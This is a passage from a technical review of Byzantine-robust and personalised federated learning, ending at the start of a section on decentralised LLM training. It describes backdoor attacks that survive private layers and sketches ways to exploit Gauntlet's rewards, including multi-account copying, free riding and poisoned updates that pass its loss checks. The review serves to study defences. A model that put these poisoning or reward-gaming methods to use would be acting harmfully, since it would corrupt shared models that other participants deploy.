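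Personalisation works better alongside a robust aggregation rule than in place of one. When 10% of FEMNIST clients sent scaled updates, Ditto reached 69.5% accuracy with plain averaging and 81.3% when the server also clipped updates. Clipping without Ditto reached 79.5%, so most of the protection in that test came from clipping. Other personalisation methods were less consistent. Per-FedAvg trains a starting point that clients can quickly adapt. With 50% of clients using false labels, it had the highest accuracy of ten methods on photographs of celebrities (75.6%), but on FEMNIST it fell to 60.4%, lower than clients achieved by training alone.

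### How much to collaborate under attack

The best penalty weight depends on facts about the other clients that an individual client does not know. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, worked out how the best degree of collaboration changes with those facts. In their framework, client *i* minimises

$$(1-c)\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)+c\,\mathcal{L}_H(\theta)$$

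where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on its own data, $\mathcal{L}_H$ is the honest clients' average loss and *c* is the collaboration level, from 0 (training alone) to 1 (one shared objective). The client cannot calculate $\mathcal{L}_H$ because it doesn't know who is honest. It therefore sends its current model to all the others, applies a robust rule to the gradients they return, and mixes the result with its own gradient in the proportions *c* and 1 − *c*.

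The simplest case is estimating an average. Let $s^2$ again be the variance of the client's sampling error, *d* the distance between its true value and the honest average, and Δ² the variance of the honest clients' true values. With *h* honest clients and a rule of quality κ, the level that minimises the proven limit on the error is

$$c^*=\frac{a}{(1+\kappa)\,a+d^2+\kappa\Delta^2},\qquad a=\Bigl(1-\frac1h\Bigr)s^2$$

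For the client in the Ditto example, $s^2$ is 0.16 and *d* is 0.2. Suppose there are 20 clients in total, Δ² is 0.04 and the rule has the smallest possible κ. Leaving out a constant factor of 3, the limits on the squared error are:

| Malicious clients | Best collaboration level | Training alone | Best level | Full collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
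| 6 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.89 |

Full collaboration is better than training alone when three clients are malicious, but worse when six are. A client with ten times as much data should collaborate less in every row, with its best level falling from 0.28 with no attackers to 0.05 with nine. For a more unusual client, with *d* = 0.6 and the original amount of data, the best level falls from 0.30 to 0.11. Attackers change this client's best choice less because it had less to gain from the other clients.

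For classifying inputs into two categories, Allouah and colleagues give an approximate formula, limited to values between 0 and 1:

$$c^*\approx\frac{\sqrt{D/m}-\Phi_i}{(f/n)\,G^2}$$

*D* measures the complexity of the kind of model, *m* is the number of examples each client holds, and $\Phi_i$ limits how much a model's expected error can differ between the client's data and the honest clients' combined data. As before, *f* of the *n* clients are malicious and *G* measures how much honest gradients disagree. The numerator determines whether a client should collaborate at all. If *D* is 100 and $\Phi_i$ is 0.2, a client with 400 examples should collaborate because √(100/400) is 0.5, which is more than 0.2, but a client with 10,000 should train alone because √(100/10,000) is only 0.1. The denominator affects how much a client should collaborate. If (*f*/*n*)*G*² is 0.6, the first client's best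 level is 0.5, and halving the number of attackers raises it to 1. The formula omits constants and logarithms, so these numbers show only the direction of each effect.

The experiments support the general pattern. In a simulation with 600 clients, 150 of them malicious, choosing the right level of collaboration halved the error compared with training alone. In tests with 20 clients on MNIST and on a dataset of phishing websites, full collaboration fell below 50% accuracy when nine clients were malicious. Intermediate levels helped most when clients had little data and three or six were malicious. The attackers only reversed the sign of their updates, which is a fairly crude attack. The proof for classification covers only losses with a single minimum, which excludes most neural networks.

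The result is harder to apply. Allouah and colleagues choose the best level after seeing how each one performed. A real client could compare levels on validation data, but the clients that most need help have the least data for this. The method also requires a separate training run for each client, so with 20 clients, every round involves 380 exchanges of a model for a gradient. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge this inefficiency and present the method mainly as a way to understand the problem.

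### Sharing only what clients have in common

Allouah and colleagues left open whether other forms of personalisation would behave the same way. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) have since studied models in which clients share a body but keep their final layers private. In each round, a client fits its private layer to one batch of data, then computes a gradient for the shared body on another batch. The server applies a robust rule to running averages of these gradients.

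Their proof removes the error floor that differences between clients cause when everyone shares one model. Much as one model can fit every client when *G* = 0, one *body* can fit every client here, provided each adds the right final layer. Once the private layers have absorbed the differences, honest clients agree increasingly well on how to improve the body, so it is harder to disguise a malicious update as ordinary variation between clients. The remaining error shrinks with more rounds and more data per client.

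The proof assumes that such a body exists, that training starts close to it, that only a small share of clients is malicious, and that each client fits its private layer exactly in every round. Toso and colleagues do not know whether the limit on malicious clients is unavoidable.

In their experiments, 50 honest and five malicious clients took part in each round. Under the mimic attack, in which malicious clients copy an honest one, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 88.5% with private final layers and 46% to 47% with one shared model. On FEMNIST, the figures were about 92.5% and 70.5%. But each CIFAR-10 client had images from only two of the ten classes. If those are equally common, a client could score 50% by guessing between them, which is more than the shared model scored. The main comparison does not include clients training alone, so it shows the benefit of a private layer more clearly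 than that of collaborating. On exam results from 139 schools, where the differences between clients were less artificial, private layers reduced the squared error by 3.5% to 17.7%.

### What the defender loses without one target

When all clients start a round from the same model, the server can compare the directions of their updates. If they start from different models, their updates can point in opposite directions even when they reach the same result. Suppose a parameter starts at 2 for one client and 5 for another, and both train it to 4. Their updates are +2 and −1. A server that looks for outliers in the raw updates would be comparing the starting points as much as the clients' data. When clients want different results, even a trusted reference update like the one in FLTrust can represent only some clients.

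The server also no longer has a single validation set that suits every client. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) describes a defence that tests every client's model on the server's trusted data and separates those with low loss from those with high loss. The defence withstood up to 50% malicious clients on three image datasets. But if one hospital's patients are all children and the trusted data come from adults, that hospital's honest model may also have a high loss. *Whom to Trust?* (2025) proposes that clients share predictions on a public dataset and give more weight to peers that are competent on each kind of example. A client can then be trusted on some inputs and not others, but someone still has to supply public data that cover every client's needs.

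Finally, the defender has no single number to improve. Suppose five honest clients would reach accuracies of 90%, 80%, 80%, 70% and 60% by training alone. Under attack, three systems produce these results:

| System | Clients' accuracies | Average | Worst client | Largest loss compared with training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95%, 90%, 90%, 85%, 50% | 82.0% | 50% | 10 points |
| B | 88%, 80%, 80%, 76%, 70% | 78.8% | 70% | 2 points |
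| C | 90%, 81%, 81%, 72%, 62% | 77.2% | 62% | None |

Each system is the most robust by one definition. Li, Hu and colleagues use the average accuracy of honest clients, and A is the most robust by that measure. The average is easy to measure in a simulation, and it suits an operator who cares about total benefit. However, a system can score well on it while serving the fifth client badly, and robust aggregation already tends to ignore that client.

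B is better if success means the highest accuracy for the worst-off honest client. That standard protects minorities, but a server that optimises for it directly can help attackers. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, and a client with false labels looks badly served because the model's predictions don't match its labels. Li, Hu and colleagues tested a fairness method that gives more weight to clients with high losses. When 20% of clients used false labels, the method's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from 90.9% to 75.1%, while an ordinary shared model lost only 1.4 points.

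C is the best of these if no client should do worse than it would by training alone. Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026), in *FedeKD*, measure each client's change in accuracy compared with local training, then report the average, the worst and the 10th percentile. Their experiments had six clients and no attackers. With so few clients, the 10th percentile depends almost entirely on the two worst results, but in a large system it would be less sensitive than the minimum to one client's unusually poor result. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) treats the same standard as a matter of safety, meaning that a method should exploit similarities between tasks but keep the error rate of separate training when sharing does not help.

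Clients can partly enforce this last standard themselves. A client can train a local model alongside the shared one, test both on its own data and keep the better one. Zhang, Elsayed and colleagues suggest a gradual version, in which a client cooperates less when the shared model does badly on its data. However, small samples make the test unreliable. If a model is 80% accurate, its measured accuracy on 50 examples has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so the client could easily miss a loss of 3 points. With 1,000 examples, the standard error is 1.3 points. The test also doesn't measure accuracy on inputs that are missing from the client's data.

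A system that shares nothing avoids harm completely, so a useful system must also provide some benefit from sharing, which attackers can make hard to guarantee. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2023) proves that sharing beats separate training when there are many tasks with similar underlying features and the proportion of outliers is far below $r^{-3/2}$, where *r* is the number of shared features. That threshold is 12.5% with four features but only 0.8% with 25. These conditions are sufficient, so sharing may still help when they do not hold.

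For a small consortium, the best minimum standard is probably that each member's model performs no worse than one trained on that member's data alone, with average improvement as a second measure. Members can check whether this standard is met, and they would have little reason to stay if it weren't. The operator of a phone network may need to judge results for groups of users instead, since many phones have too little data for a meaningful test.

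### Giving each client its own group of helpers

Some recent defences accept that there is no common target and try to find the right collaborators for each client. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *FedCAP*, combine this with detection. One round works as follows:

1. The server compares clients' previous updates and gives each client its own weighted average of their models. Client *i*'s weight in client *k*'s model is proportional to $e^{\alpha s_{ki}}$, where $s_{ki}$ is the cosine of the angle between their updates and α controls how selective the average is.
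2. Each client trains its customised model and sends back the update. It also trains a private model with a penalty like Ditto's.
3. The server adds each update to that client's starting point to recover the full trained model, then subtracts a common global model. This gives all the updates the same reference point.
4. If an adjusted update is longer than a fixed limit, the server permanently removes the client.

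The third step solves the problem of the clients that started at 2 and 5. If the global model is at 3, both adjusted updates are +1. The first step is meant to make attackers easier to detect over time. Malicious clients receive models built mostly from each other's contributions, so their models get steadily worse and their updates get longer until those updates exceed the limit.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested FedCAP on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, each holding two classes, and 30% of them malicious. Honest clients' average accuracy was between 84.0% and 85.0% under six attacks. Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that Krum would rate highly, ranged from 52.0% to 82.4%, and FLTrust fell to 20.7% when attackers scaled up their updates. FedCAP's results are good by the first definition of robustness, but the average would not show whether a few honest clients got inaccurate models. The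 server also needs access to individual updates, so ordinary secure aggregation would prevent customisation and detection. *EBS-CFL* (2025) addresses part of this problem for clustering with a protocol that filters malicious gradients while hiding the gradients and each client's group from the server.

An attacker could instead imitate its target's group by training honestly on similar data until the target gives it a high weight, then adding a small harmful change to each update. Suppose the target's update has a length of 1, and the attacker sends the same update plus a harmful component of length 0.5 at a right angle to it. The cosine similarity between the two updates is still 0.89. With α at 10, one of the values in the experiments, the attacker would get seven times the weight of an honest client whose cosine similarity is 0.7. The attacker's update is only 12% longer than the target's,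 so a check on length may not detect it.

The attacker would need to estimate the target's update. In FedCAP, the attacker's own customised model could help, because the server builds it mostly from similar clients. Two of the six attacks kept malicious updates within the spread of honest ones, and FedCAP still reached 84.0% and 84.4% against them. But both attacks start from the average of all clients' updates, so these results do not cover an attacker that copies one client's group.

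Konstantin, Zachow and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Space*, let each client, rather than the server, decide which models to accept. In their system, LIGHTYEAR, every client sends its model to every other client. The recipient uses its own validation data to measure how the received model's predictions would respond to small changes in the final layer's parameters, and compares this pattern with that of its own model. It averages only the models whose agreement score is at least 0.6. The influence of other clients also shrinks by 5% each round, to about 8% of its original strength after 50 rounds.

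The tests used five datasets, four of them medical, with five to eight clients. LIGHTYEAR remained stable even when most clients were faulty, because each client judges the others against its own model and needs no honest majority. The faulty clients added random noise, reversed the sign of their models or sent random parameters. All three produce models that behave very differently from honest ones, so the tests provide little evidence about faulty clients that imitate honest ones. Konstantin and colleagues note that a useful model from a client with very different data can get a low score. Conversely, a client with a flawed model may prefer others with the same flaw.

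LIGHTYEAR suits small groups better than large ones because of how much data clients must send. With ten clients and a 44 MB model, each client would upload 396 MB per round if it sent nine separate copies, and every member would see every other member's full model. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) proposes a method that uses clients' gradients to choose collaborators as training proceeds, without fixed groups. Its proof does not cover rounds in which only some clients take part, which occur in every cross-device system. A client that can choose its own helpers can still judge them only by the behaviour it can test, and a careful impostor would behave normally on those inputs.

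## Whether personalisation protects clients from backdoors

The tests that clients use to choose their helpers will probably miss a backdoor, because it has no effect until the trigger appears. Personalisation might still protect clients, because an attacker cannot change layers that a client keeps private, and training on the client's own clean data might dilute or erase whatever the attacker put in the shared layers. Early experiments supported this, but a backdoor in the shared layers reaches every client that uses them, and later attacks have exploited this.

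### Why private layers can stop a backdoor or fail to

Many image classifiers have a body, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer, which turns the features into a label. In FedRep and similar methods, clients share the body and keep their final layers private. Suppose the body gives dogs the features (1, 0, 0) and cats the features (0, 1, 0), and an attacker wants the model to label dogs as cats whenever the trigger is present.

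The poisoned body might give triggered images features of their own, such as (0, 0, 1). The attacker's final layer learns to map the third feature to "cat". An honest client has no triggered images, so its final layer never learns this mapping and the backdoor usually fails.

Alternatively, the poisoned body might give triggered dogs the same features as real cats. Any final layer that recognises real cats will then classify triggered dogs as cats, even if it has been retrained on clean data.

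### Which methods helped in the first experiments

*Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of backdoors in personalised models. It tested four attacks against six personalisation methods, using handwritten characters from 200 clients and CIFAR-10 photographs spread over 100 clients. A single attacker took part in every tenth round and could alter only its own data. On CIFAR-10, poisoned images made up about 0.55% of the training data, yet the strongest attack succeeded 97.5% of the time against plain averaging on the larger of two networks.

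| Method | What each client has of its own | Effect on backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A copy of the finished shared model, trained further | None, even after 50 passes over the client's data |
| Ditto | A full model that a penalty pulls towards the shared one | Very little |
| FedEM | Its own mixture of several shared models | None |
| pFedMe | A full model with a similar penalty | Some, but less with more local training |
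| FedBN | Normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network | All four attacks below 20% on the larger network with CIFAR-10 |
| FedRep | The final layer | Strongest attack below 20%, the others below 10% |

Ditto's result may seem surprising. In the previous section's example, a penalty weight of 0.1 passed on only one eleventh of a shift in the shared model. But that example assumed that the client's own data pull the parameter back. If *h* measures the strength of this pull, the fraction passed on is

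$$\frac{\lambda}{h+\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.1, this is about 9% when *h* is 1, but 91% when *h* is 0.01. Clean data contain no triggered images, so training on them may barely counteract the changes that create a backdoor. In the experiments with λ = 0.1, the strongest attack still succeeded 95.6% of the time on the larger network.

FedRep's shared body had learned the backdoor too. When Qin and colleagues plotted its features, most of the triggered images formed a separate cluster, like the (0, 0, 1) case above. Honest clients were protected because their final layers had not learned to connect that cluster with the attacker's chosen answer.

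This finding led to a defence called Simple-Tuning. After training, each client replaces its final layer with a random one and trains only that layer on its own data. For models trained with plain averaging, this cut the strongest attack's success rate from 97.5% to 47.2% on the larger network and from 76.7% to 13.8% on the smaller one. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly. Retraining the existing final layer without resetting it had no effect, probably because the layer already classified clean images correctly, so further training barely changed it.

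### Attacks designed for personalised models

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed in *BapFL* that keeping final layers private does not always protect clients from backdoors. The attacker controls its own training as well as its data. It puts the backdoor entirely in the shared body and makes the backdoor work with many different final layers, so it does not need to know any honest client's layer. Of six defences the researchers tried, including Simple-Tuning, only Multi-Krum was effective, but a modified attack reached a 70.6% success rate against it.

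Later attacks make backdoors harder to remove by tying them to what the model needs for its main task. *Lurking in the Shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents PFedBA, which uses a trigger that closely aligns learning the backdoor with learning the main task. Bad-PFL exploits natural features of the classes. DCInject (Birhan, Wesego and colleagues, 2026) changes properties of the whole image, such as its overall brightness, instead of adding a small patch as older attacks do. Local training has less effect on such backdoors because removing them could also mean unlearning something useful.

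The table gives each attack's success rate. The PFedBA figures come from tests in *BDPFL* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), and the figures for the last three attacks come from Birhan and colleagues. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs.

| Attack | What clients kept private | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BapFL | Final layer (FedPer, a method similar to FedRep) | MNIST 94.2%, Fashion-MNIST 80.9%, CIFAR-10 58.9% |
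| PFedBA | Probably nothing | MNIST 98.7%, Fashion-MNIST 97.4%, CIFAR-10 100% |
| Bad-PFL | Normalisation layers (FedBN) | CIFAR-10 91.6%, CIFAR-100 98.2%, SVHN 99.2%, GTSRB 99.2% |
| DCInject, adaptive version | Normalisation layers (FedBN) | CIFAR-10 96.8%, CIFAR-100 96.8%, SVHN 99.4%, GTSRB 100% |
| BadNet, from 2017 | Normalisation layers (FedBN) | CIFAR-10 94.9%, CIFAR-100 92.2%, SVHN 97.8%, GTSRB 94.8% |

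These figures do not show which attack is strongest, because the settings differ. Only the BapFL tests involved private final layers. Zhu and colleagues appear to use plain averaging as their undefended case, so their PFedBA figures may not measure how well personalisation resists the attack.

Birhan and colleagues found that BadNet, which was not designed for personalised models, succeeded about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 under FedBN, where Qin and colleagues had found rates below 20%. One likely reason is that attackers took part more often. Birhan and colleagues made 10 of 100 clients malicious and selected ten clients per round, so an average of one attacker took part in each round, ten times as many as in the earlier study. Ye and colleagues also found that FedBN gave negligible protection against simple data poisoning.

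DCInject was also harder to remove after training than BadNet. Birhan and colleagues applied I-BAU, a method for removing backdoors from trained models, to models trained on CIFAR-10. On one network, it cut BadNet's success rate from 98% to 59% but DCInject's only from 98% to 90%. On another, BadNet's success rate fell to 10%, while that of the adaptive version of DCInject fell to 66%.

### An experiment with aircraft engines

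Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, tested FedRep on a task where a backdoor could lead to deaths. Their model uses sensor readings to predict how many more operating cycles an engine will last and whether it is within 30 cycles of failure. The data came from a NASA simulation. Four clients, representing airlines, each had 50 engines. Two clients had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types.

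The clients shared the model's body and kept its two output layers private. The one malicious client added a trigger, an abnormal temperature reading, to 30% of its training samples and labelled those engines healthy. The attack success rate was the share of test samples from engines close to failure that the model classified as "not faulty" when the trigger was present.

Without an attack, personalisation was very useful. FedRep closed about 70% of the gap in prediction error between training alone and pooling all the data, while plain averaging closed none of it. The researchers then ran the attack five times with different random seeds:

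| Run | Round of the chosen model | Success on the attacker's model | Average success on the three honest clients' models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 0.800 | 0.814 | −0.014 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.182 | 0.141 | +0.041 |
| 3 | 45 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.617 | 0.612 | +0.005 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.481 | 0.599 | −0.118 |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 31.8 ± 15.5 | 0.616 ± 0.311 | 0.633 ± 0.320 | −0.017 ± 0.060 |

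The backdoor worked about as well on honest clients' models as on the attacker's own, with a difference close to zero (95% confidence interval −0.091 to +0.057). If private layers had isolated honest clients, it would have worked much better on the attacker's model. With five runs, a small advantage for honest clients remains possible, but a large one is unlikely in this setting.

Under plain averaging, the backdoor's success rate was 0.949 ± 0.079, about 32 percentage points higher than the average for honest clients under FedRep. This difference does not establish whether FedRep weakened the backdoor for everyone, because the 95% interval for the FedRep average runs from 0.235 to 1.031. (The upper end exceeds 1 only because the calculation does not cap rates at 1.) The true average could therefore be about a quarter or as high as under plain averaging.

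Even with an exact average, a group of airlines could not predict how often the trigger would fool their model, because they would deploy the result of a single run. By the same method, a 95% interval for the next run covers the whole range from 0 to 1. With 500 runs, researchers could estimate the average to within about 3 percentage points, but if individual runs still varied this much, the trigger might rarely fool one group's model and always fool another's.

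Mitra and colleagues attribute FedRep's lower average attack success rate to early stopping. They kept the model from whichever round scored best on ordinary test data, and the two runs with the earliest best rounds had the lowest attack success rates. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare the methods at a fixed round. It may also be incomplete, because plain averaging can peak early too, as it did at round 12 in one run without an attack. Private layers may therefore slow a backdoor's spread without stopping it.

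An airline would not notice this attack from ordinary tests. Under plain averaging, the typical error in predicted engine life was 16.9 cycles with the backdoor and 16.6 without. Mitra and colleagues recommend testing models on triggered inputs as well, but an operator can test only the triggers it thinks of.

Using Krum to combine the clients' updates to the shared body reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.8%, compared with 6.4% for Krum without personalisation. The prediction error under attack rose from 15.8 cycles with FedRep alone to 17.6 with Krum added, because Krum uses only one client's update per round. Most of the protection came from Krum, and the benefit of adding FedRep is uncertain. With six clients, FedRep with Krum did slightly worse than Krum alone (4.2% against 3.4%), and on a harder dataset it did slightly better (14.7% against 16.1%).

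Krum's guarantee requires at least five clients when one is malicious, so it did not apply to the four-client tests. The attacker also did not try to evade Krum. Mitra and colleagues cite another 2026 attack that bypassed Multi-Krum and reached success rates of up to 97%.

### Filtering the shared model on each client

BDPFL, the defence that Zhu and colleagues proposed, gives each client two full models. One round works as follows:

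1. The client receives the shared model and keeps a separate private model from earlier rounds.
2. It trains both on its own data. Each model also learns to match the other's predictions, a technique called distillation.
3. For each layer, the client computes a heatmap of the image regions that most affect the answer, and trains the two models to have similar heatmaps. If a backdoored model focuses on a trigger and a clean one on the object, this should push the first towards the second.
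4. The client sends back its copy of the shared model and keeps the private one.

Zhu and colleagues expect backdoors to spread mainly through deeper layers, so they give layer *l* a weight of 1/(1 + γ*l*). With γ = 1, the first layer has a weight of 1/2 and the ninth 1/10. They write that the weights apply when the private model learns from the shared one, but their formulas apply them when the shared model learns from the private one. Anyone who implements the method will have to work out which is right.

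The tests used 100 clients, with ten in each round, three of them malicious. BDPFL reduced the success rates of three established attacks from 53–82% to 1.5–4.6%. It also reduced the success rate of BapFL to at most 2.1% and that of PFedBA to at most 6.2%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80–86%, slightly higher than without the defence in most tests and much higher in one. Without the heatmaps, one attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 14.7% of the time instead of 2.5%, and accuracy was almost ten percentage points lower.

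Multi-Krum had already reduced the success rates of the three established attacks to between 5% and 9%. Attack success rates under BDPFL were 0.5 to 7.0 points lower than under Multi-Krum, and accuracy was 1.4 to 6.3 points higher. Training two models roughly doubles a client's work, and computing heatmaps adds more, but Zhu and colleagues give no timings. The amount of data a client uploads does not change. The server does not need to inspect individual updates, so the method could work with secure aggregation.

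The BDPFL paper also reports tests of four other attacks, and describes some advanced ones as "similar to adaptive attacks" because they try to make a poisoned model's heatmaps look clean. BDPFL kept the success rates of all four below 4%, while fine-tuning based on the work of Qin and colleagues left them between 19% and 55%. However, none of these attacks was designed to defeat BDPFL itself. An attacker who knew the defence could try to make the two models' heatmaps agree while keeping the backdoor.

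### Sharing only some layers

FL-PLAS (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is simpler. Each client trains a full model but uploads only the early layers. The server averages these and sends them back, and the client attaches its own final layers before training again. This is close to FedPer, but Zhang and colleagues chose which layers to upload to block backdoors rather than to improve accuracy.

They used 100 clients, with 30 in each round. The table shows the average success rate on honest clients' models when 90% of clients were malicious, and the accuracy of those models on clean data:

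| Test | Success, plain averaging | Success, FL-PLAS | Accuracy, FL-PLAS | Accuracy, plain averaging without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, added mark | 100% | 10% | 94% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, added mark | 35% | 5% | 76% | 79% |
| CIFAR-100, added mark | 49% | 1% | 47% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10, green cars as birds | 46% | 0.4% | 77% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, rare aircraft images | 84% | 47% | 75% | 79% |

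Few defences work at all when 90% of clients are malicious. FLTrust did about as well on four of the five tests, but it requires clean data at the server. In the last row, the backdoor still worked almost half the time, which is a serious weakness. Backdoors based on rare images also got past RoFL's limit on update length.

FL-PLAS adds no computation, and it should work with secure aggregation because the server needs only the sum of the shared layers. It also sends slightly less data, but the reduction is tiny if only the final layer stays private. The classifier makes up less than 0.4% of the parameters in five common networks that Zhang and colleagues list.

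The attackers in these tests poisoned their data without adapting to the defence. BapFL targets this design, and its 58.9% success rate against FedPer on CIFAR-10 is a better guide than the 5% in the table to how well an informed attacker might do against FL-PLAS. The two figures come from different networks and settings, so a direct test could give a different result.

### What predicts protection

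Keeping later layers private has the strongest evidence, but the protection depends on exactly how many layers clients share. On CIFAR-10 with 90% of clients malicious, Zhang and colleagues found that sharing 12 layers instead of 11 raised the backdoor's success rate from 10.9% to 36.9%, while accuracy improved by only 0.4 points. The best number of layers to share will differ between networks, and an operator cannot find it by measuring ordinary accuracy.

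The studies differ on which part of a model contains a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues combined parts of clean and poisoned models on MNIST. A poisoned body with a clean final layer gave the attacker's answer 10% of the time, no more than expected by chance, while a clean body with a poisoned final layer gave it every time. In their tests with 11 shared layers, the backdoor's success rate was 35 percentage points higher on attackers' models than on honest clients' models. That difference was almost zero in the aircraft study.

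Both results could be correct for different backdoors, as in the example with cats and dogs. The number of classes may also matter. With ten classes, an honest client's final layer could assign unfamiliar features to any of them. The engine model has only two, so the attacker only has to move the features to the "healthy" side. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same attack on both kinds of task.

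Longer local training does not reliably protect clients from backdoors. When Qin and colleagues doubled pFedMe's local training from three passes to six, the strongest attack's success rate rose by about 15%, because malicious clients also had more time to train. Resetting the final layer and then retraining it protected clients better than training the full model for 50 more passes.

Differences between clients' data sometimes help protect against backdoors. Qin and colleagues found that under FedBN the strongest attack did better when every client had similar data, and on the larger network the protection disappeared. Zhu and colleagues found that undefended models resisted one attack better when clients' data differed more. But the adaptive version of DCInject succeeded 95.9% to 97.2% of the time whether clients' data were very different or almost the same. Differences may therefore protect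 against simple backdoors but not against those designed to work across clients.

Backdoors also succeeded less often when attackers made up a smaller share of each round. In the aircraft study, adding two honest clients to the original four cut the success rate under plain averaging from 94.9% to 45.8%. In tests without a defence by Zhu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 81.6% with ten clients per round to 51.2% with 80. If the number of attackers stayed at three, they made up less than 4% of the 80 clients, and the backdoor still worked about half the time.

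Private final layers are worth using in a system that must withstand capable attackers, because they add little overhead and stop many simple backdoors, but they shouldn't be the only defence. A robust aggregation rule can also limit what reaches the shared layers. The most useful next test would be an attack designed to defeat both defences together, with separate results for each honest client and enough runs to show how often the combined defence fails.

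## Open training of language models over the internet

Since 2025, strangers have trained language models together over the internet for cryptocurrency. The best-documented project combined payment, compression and screening in one working system. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays in its own currency, TAO. Bittensor is divided into markets called subnets, each with its own task and scoring rules. Anyone can register as a client (Bittensor's term is "miner") without giving a name or asking permission. Participants called validators score the clients' work, and the scores determine what each client earns.

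Unlike in ordinary federated learning, the system assigns public web text to clients as training data. Clients post their updates publicly and all train a single shared model. The system therefore avoids most of the problems that privacy and heterogeneity cause for other defences, but it must still handle cheating and limited bandwidth.

Without compression, bandwidth alone would rule out large models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* puts typical upload speeds at around 60 Mb/s. If clients sent full 32-bit updates and each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the model could have at most about 600 million parameters.

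### How Gauntlet scores and pays clients

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced the scoring system, Gauntlet, in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. In each round, a validator picks a few clients at random and measures how much each one's update improves the model:

$$\text{loss score}=L(\theta_t)-L(\theta_t-\beta\Delta)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the shared model, Δ is the client's update, β is a small step size and *L* is the model's loss on a random sample of the training data. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.496, the client scores 0.004. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score.

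These scores vary a lot from round to round, even for a client that never changes its method. The order of clients within a round is more reliable, so the validator ranks the clients it has just tested and updates a long-term rating for each. It uses OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, which can compare players who rarely meet.

The loss score cannot show whether a client did its own work, because a copied update improves the model as much as the original. Gauntlet therefore assigns each client its own portion of the data in every round. The validator calculates a second loss score on that portion and compares it with the score on random data. A client that trained on its assigned data should usually score better on that data than on random data, while a copier should do so only about half the time. The validator records each comparison as +1 or −1 and keeps a running average,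 μ, which stays near zero for copiers. This should also catch the free riders that Lin and colleagues studied, who disguise an old shared update as new work.

The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group of clients. Each update must arrive on time and in the right format. Clients also report two parameter values from each of the model's tensors (blocks of parameters), which shows whether they are training the current model. Every combined update moves each parameter by a fixed amount, so the validator can use these values to estimate how many steps a client is behind. It allows a lag of up to three steps. Each time a client fails a quick check, the validator multiplies μ by 0.75, so four failures in a row reduce μ to about a third.

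A client's final score is its rating multiplied by μ. To set payments, the validator subtracts the lowest score from each client's score, squares the result and divides the reward in proportion to these squares. A client 10 points above the minimum gets a weight of 100, while ten clients each 1 point above it get 10 in total. Lidin and colleagues chose this formula so that someone with ten graphics processors (GPUs) would use them to make one excellent update instead of ten mediocre ones.

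Squaring does not discourage every use of multiple accounts. The owner of ten accounts could train one update on the data assigned to all ten and submit it from each with small changes. Each copy would be as good as an update made with all the owner's hardware, so the owner would earn well from the extra accounts. The assigned-data test might still catch some copies, because each account's assigned data would have less effect on the combined update.

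Subtracting the lowest score can also reward free riders. If three clients score 8, 0 and −2, their weights are 100, 4 and 0, so the client with a score of zero gets almost 4% of the reward for useless work. If the worst client scored −10 instead, the weights would be 324, 100 and 0, and the free rider would get about 24%. Under this formula, a free rider could profit from opening a second account that performs as badly as possible.

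### The first open run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Validators could test five clients per round. The system combined only the updates of the 15 clients with the highest scores, weighting them equally.

The finished model scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a passage, and 59.2% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. A model trained centrally for the same number of steps scored 51.0% and 58.9%. In the first half of training, loss fell faster in the open run than in the central run. Lidin and colleagues suggest that the rewards led clients to process more data than the standard script required. They estimate that the clients used 100 to 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while the central run used 120 billion, so the results do not show how efficiently the clients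 used data.

In simulations, a client that processed twice as much data earned a higher rating, and the rating of a client three steps behind soon fell. Neither client was designed to deceive the validator.

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a client may still do harm that the scoring does not detect, or send one destructive update before its score falls. If 25 clients took part, each would face the full test in only one round in five on average. To limit the damage from a single update, the system scales all updates to the same length before combining them, then keeps only the sign of each value in the result. This prevents a client from dominating by sending huge numbers, but it does not stop 15 or fewer colluding clients from pushing the model in a harmful direction.

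Backdoors may be the more serious risk. The validator's random text is unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger, so an update with a backdoor can get a normal loss score. A client could train honestly on its assigned data, add some poisoned examples and pass every test. Its good score would earn it money and a place among the 15 in round after round, with about 7% of the total weight. Lycklama and colleagues considered such persistent attackers unlikely in very large phone networks, but this system favours them because it keeps selecting clients that score well.

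### Covenant-72B

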